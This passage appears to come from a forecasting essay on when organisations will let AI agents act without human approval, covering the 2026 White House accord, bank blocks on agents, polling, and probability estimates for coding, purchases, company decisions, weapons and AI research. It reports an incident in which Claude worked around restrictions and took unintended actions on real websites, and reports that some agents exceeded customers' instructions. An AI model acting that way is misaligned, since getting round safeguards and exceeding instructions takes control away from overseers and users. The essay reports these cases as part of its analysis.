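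On 29 September, President Trump and six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's term for AI. The companies were Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and Elon Musk's SpaceX, which owns xAI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of checks: controls on models during training and use, an internal team to test those controls, an outside auditor, and a committee of independent board members. The companies should also make sure their models don't hack into systems or enter them in unintended ways.

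The accord had no deadlines until December. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists what the companies then promised:

| Deadline | Commitment |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal safety team, hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls |
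| 31 January 2027 | Aim to hold a board committee meeting to review compliance |

No date has been set for the auditors to finish. According to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, the planned controls will monitor models to ensure they don't access systems "in unexpected ways". This monitoring could make agents safer, but none of the commitments requires a person to approve an agent's actions.

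The accord also creates no legal duties. Trump called it morally binding, and *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summarises one of its terms as "police yourselves". A company that broke its promises would risk its reputation and perhaps a stricter law later. That risk might be enough to make companies take cheap precautions, such as hiring an auditor, but it is much less likely to make them keep a promise if doing so means losing the lead in AI research.

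Rivals in other countries are outside the accord. China has regulated public generative AI services since 2023 and has required labels on AI-generated content since 2025, but neither set of rules requires a person to approve an agent's actions. A common international rule looks unlikely soon. At a summit in India in February, the American delegation rejected global governance of AI (White House, *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit*, 2026). By July, the two countries were moving further apart, according to Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026).

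Governments can still act quickly when they want to. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* notes that in June, the US government used export controls to suspend all foreign nationals' access to two of Anthropic's models.

#### Banks, public opinion and incidents

Businesses can also refuse to deal with agents. In October 2026, Jamie Dimon, the chief executive of JPMorgan Chase, said the bank was blocking outside AI agents from logging in to customer accounts or acting on them. He cited security risks, according to *'You don't want rogue agents'* (Hong, 2026). The bank also warned that customers who give an agent their login details will bear any losses. *Major US Banks Move to Block AI Agents Over Account Access Concerns* (Abdullahi, 2026) describes similar restrictions at other large American banks.

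There is little evidence of harm so far. EconoTimes' *JPMorgan Blocks Some Credential-Sharing Services That Let AI Agents Move Money* (2026) cites an Axios report, which Reuters couldn't immediately verify, that some agents seemed to have exceeded customers' instructions. The article describes a block on services that reuse customers' passwords rather than on all agents, so the bank might eventually accept an agent with separate, limited access. Banks also have a commercial motive to block agents, because an agent that moved savings to whichever bank paid the most interest would benefit customers but cost JPMorgan money.

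Unlike a law, these blocks work by making an agent less valuable to its owner. They could end suddenly, because a bank that let agents in safely might win customers from banks that kept them out.

In a September poll of 2,140 American adults by the polling centre AP-NORC, 64% said AI was developing too quickly and 8% said too slowly (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). Majorities of both Democrats (76%) and Republicans (54%) said too quickly. About eight in ten adults wanted the government to make keeping AI under human control a priority. The poll's margin of error was 2.9 percentage points.

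But we can't tell from these answers which uses people would restrict, or what they would give up. The public also has no obvious political ally. When AP-NORC asked which party would handle AI better, 23% chose the Democrats, 21% the Republicans, and 39% trusted neither. American concern about AI could do more to slow it if one party took up the issue, as Germany's Greens took up opposition to nuclear power.

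Incidents have already led developers to restrict their own agents. In October 2026 Anthropic suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, usually by working around a restriction instead of stopping. This is real restraint, because tests without the internet are less realistic. But Anthropic gives up much less than it would by restricting customers' agents, and it can reverse the decision whenever it likes.

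A much worse incident could have a lasting effect. AI Impacts observes that people still cite the Fukushima accident when they oppose nuclear power and the Tuskegee study when they oppose challenge trials, though it is unsure whether such events cause opposition or just give opponents a good example. In the Forecasting Research Institute's survey, the median expert gave a 62% chance that AI would cause at least 50 deaths or $100 billion of damage in a single event by 2050. If such an event happened, experts gave a one-in-four chance that it would happen by 2031. Multiplying the two gives about a 16% chance of such an event by 2031, though combining medians is only a rough guide.

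### What should we expect by the end of 2028?

The table applies the conditions to five uses of agents. For company decisions, it considers routine ones such as small orders and refunds.

| Use | Lone gain | Free rivals | Captures value | Harms others | Hard to detect | Small steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Consumer purchases | No | Yes | Yes | No | No | Yes |
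| Company decisions | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Weapons | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| AI research | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

If the historical pattern holds, four of the five uses should spread. But eleven cases are too few to produce reliable probabilities, so any percentage for a particular use is partly a guess.

#### Coding

A software firm can let an agent fix spelling mistakes on its website this month and change its payment system next year without asking anyone for permission. The firm saves engineers' time from the start and bears much of the loss when the code is faulty. If automated tests keep getting better at catching serious mistakes, there is perhaps an 80% chance that by the end of 2028 most organisations with coding agents will let them make routine changes to live software without human review.

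The best reason to doubt this forecast is the caution companies expressed in VentureBeat's August survey. The forecast would be wrong if a survey that followed the same companies over time showed that most of those that had dropped review were bringing it back by late 2027.

#### Consumer purchases

Shoppers rarely compete with each other, so they face little competitive pressure to use agents. Banks are blocking agents, customers bear the losses from mistakes, and surveys show little enthusiasm for letting agents buy things without approval. If all of this continues, there is about a 75% chance that fewer than a quarter of American adults will let an agent pay for something without their approval in a typical month of 2028.

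Pressure to use agents will probably appear first where supply is limited, as with concert tickets and medical appointments. The broader forecast would be wrong if a large bank or retailer promised to refund customers for agents' mistakes and most of its customers then let agents act without asking for approval.

#### Company decisions

Autonomy in companies is unusually hard to detect because a manager's signature doesn't show whether the manager made the decision. Some of the harm from agents' mistakes falls on outsiders, such as a customer whose refund an agent wrongly refuses. There is about an 85% chance that by the end of 2028 most large firms with agents will let them make some routine decisions alone. That probability would be much lower if insurers refused to cover mistakes by unsupervised agents.

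As Drexler argued, however, a firm gains little by removing the person who makes its strategic decisions. Those decisions also depend on knowledge of the company that an agent may lack. METR's two-hour tasks are ones that would take a new employee or freelancer two hours, rather than someone who already knows the project. There is probably a less than 5% chance that any of the world's 500 largest companies will give an agent control of its overall strategy for a year, with no human approval of major steps. If a smaller firm tried this and clearly outperformed its competitors, that would be a reason to raise the estimate.

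From December 2027, the EU's oversight rules will provide a test of whether requiring human oversight limits the use of autonomous agents. Firms can comply while agents make most of the decisions if regulators accept a signature as proof of oversight, but they will have to slow down or pay for more attentive reviewers if regulators check how often mistakes are caught.

#### Weapons

Armed forces meet all six conditions, and the government that gives permission is also the buyer. Outsiders can't easily tell whether a drone has a pilot, since a software update could remove the need for one. A 2024 U.S. Department of Defense publication has a section headed "Lethal Autonomous Weapons Use Certain". The department has a stake in the matter, but jamming in Ukraine has already given both sides a reason to use drones that finish an attack on their own.

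If a major war with heavy jamming is under way in 2028, there is about a 90% chance that at least one side will be routinely using such drones. The chance that a government will openly admit to regularly using weapons that choose human targets without approval is lower, perhaps 50%, partly because governments have reasons to keep quiet. A general agent is very unlikely to be running a whole military campaign by then.

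Eisikovits accepts that the arms-race argument has force, but warns that it leads governments to neglect agreements with their adversaries. If the United States, China and Russia all signed a treaty that included inspections of weapons' software, it would overturn the forecast for weapons that choose their own targets. A cheap radio link that resisted jamming would weaken the case for drones that finish attacks without an operator.

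#### AI research

An AI lab doesn't need permission to let agents run its experiments, and outsiders can't easily see how much it delegates. It can start by giving them an afternoon's work, then assign longer projects as results improve. The September accord, which covers six companies, doesn't limit how much research they automate. There is about an 85% chance that by the end of 2028 at least one leading lab will let agents plan and carry out projects lasting several weeks without approving each experiment.

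There is perhaps a 25% chance that a lab will let agents choose most of its research priorities. This is a bigger step because models are still weaker at choosing a direction than at carrying out the work. A pause that competitors could verify would overturn both estimates. So would internal records from 2028 showing that most code changes still needed human help, as they did at Google in 2026.

### How do these expectations compare with published forecasts?

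The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) has surveyed experts regularly since 2025. Its 339 members come from industry, universities and other fields (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, 2025). The median expert expected AI to assist with 18% of American working hours in 2030. Manifold's *Share of US work hours assisted by AI in 2030?*, a small prediction market on the same question, lists the panel's figures for earlier years as 4% in 2025 and 8% in 2027. The market's traders forecast a higher share for 2030, with a median between 20% and 25%.

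These figures are a poor measure of autonomy. An hour counts as assisted whether someone asks a chatbot one question or supervises 20 agents. Work that an agent does alone might not count at all, because no person spends time on it.

A forecast about tiny companies is more relevant to delegation. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the panel's median expert gave a 50% chance that three companies with at most five full-time employees would each be worth $10 billion by the end of 2032, and a 5% chance by the end of 2027. A company that small and valuable would have to delegate a great deal to software or contractors. Those odds fit the view that broad delegation will remain rare in 2028, although a high valuation can also reflect investors' hopes.

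Several forecasts of what AI can do have already come true early. In late 2025 the median expert expected the best model to solve 14% of a set of hard programming problems in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed, about five years early, although the test had only 15 problems, so this meant solving five.

The panel was also too cautious about long tasks. In spring 2026, the median expert expected AI to be able to complete software tasks up to 3.4 hours long with 80% reliability by the end of the year. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that a model reached 3.1 hours before the survey closed. The same experts thought AI was as likely as not to reach eight-hour tasks by 2030.

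It is less clear whether AI has reached eight hours at 80% reliability. The best models now have about a 50% chance of completing a week-long (40-hour) task. On the simplified curve with β equal to 1, that implies 80% reliability on ten-hour tasks. But in the spring, the highest figures were about 12 hours at 50% and an hour and a half at 80%, a ratio of eight, which would put today's models at only five hours. By either estimate, they have probably passed the forecast for the end of 2026.

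AI progressed even faster in mathematics. LEAP's experts gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or help solve, a Millennium Prize problem by 2040. In November 2026, a mathematician at Anthropic used Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, one of those problems. Individual specialists have also been too cautious. Cotra, who works at METR, made forecasts about software engineering in January 2026 that seemed much too conservative to her a month later.

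These misses are a reason to expect agents to handle more than the median expert predicted, which matters most for coding and AI research. They are weaker evidence about shopping, where limited access and a lack of benefit hold people back more than the agents' ability does. METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025) cited recent trends suggesting that agents might match human researchers on months-long projects in under a decade. Progress since then makes an earlier date plausible, though labs may not let agents do such projects alone even if they can.

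Experts also expect governments to intervene more often. In LEAP's mid-2026 survey, the median expert gave a 25% chance that the United States, Britain or the EU would restrict an AI system's first public release on safety grounds by 2028, and a 50% chance by 2030. The June export controls didn't count, because the models were already public. A restriction on new models would slow growth in agents' capabilities but limit their autonomy less in the short term, since people could still give existing models much more freedom than they do now.
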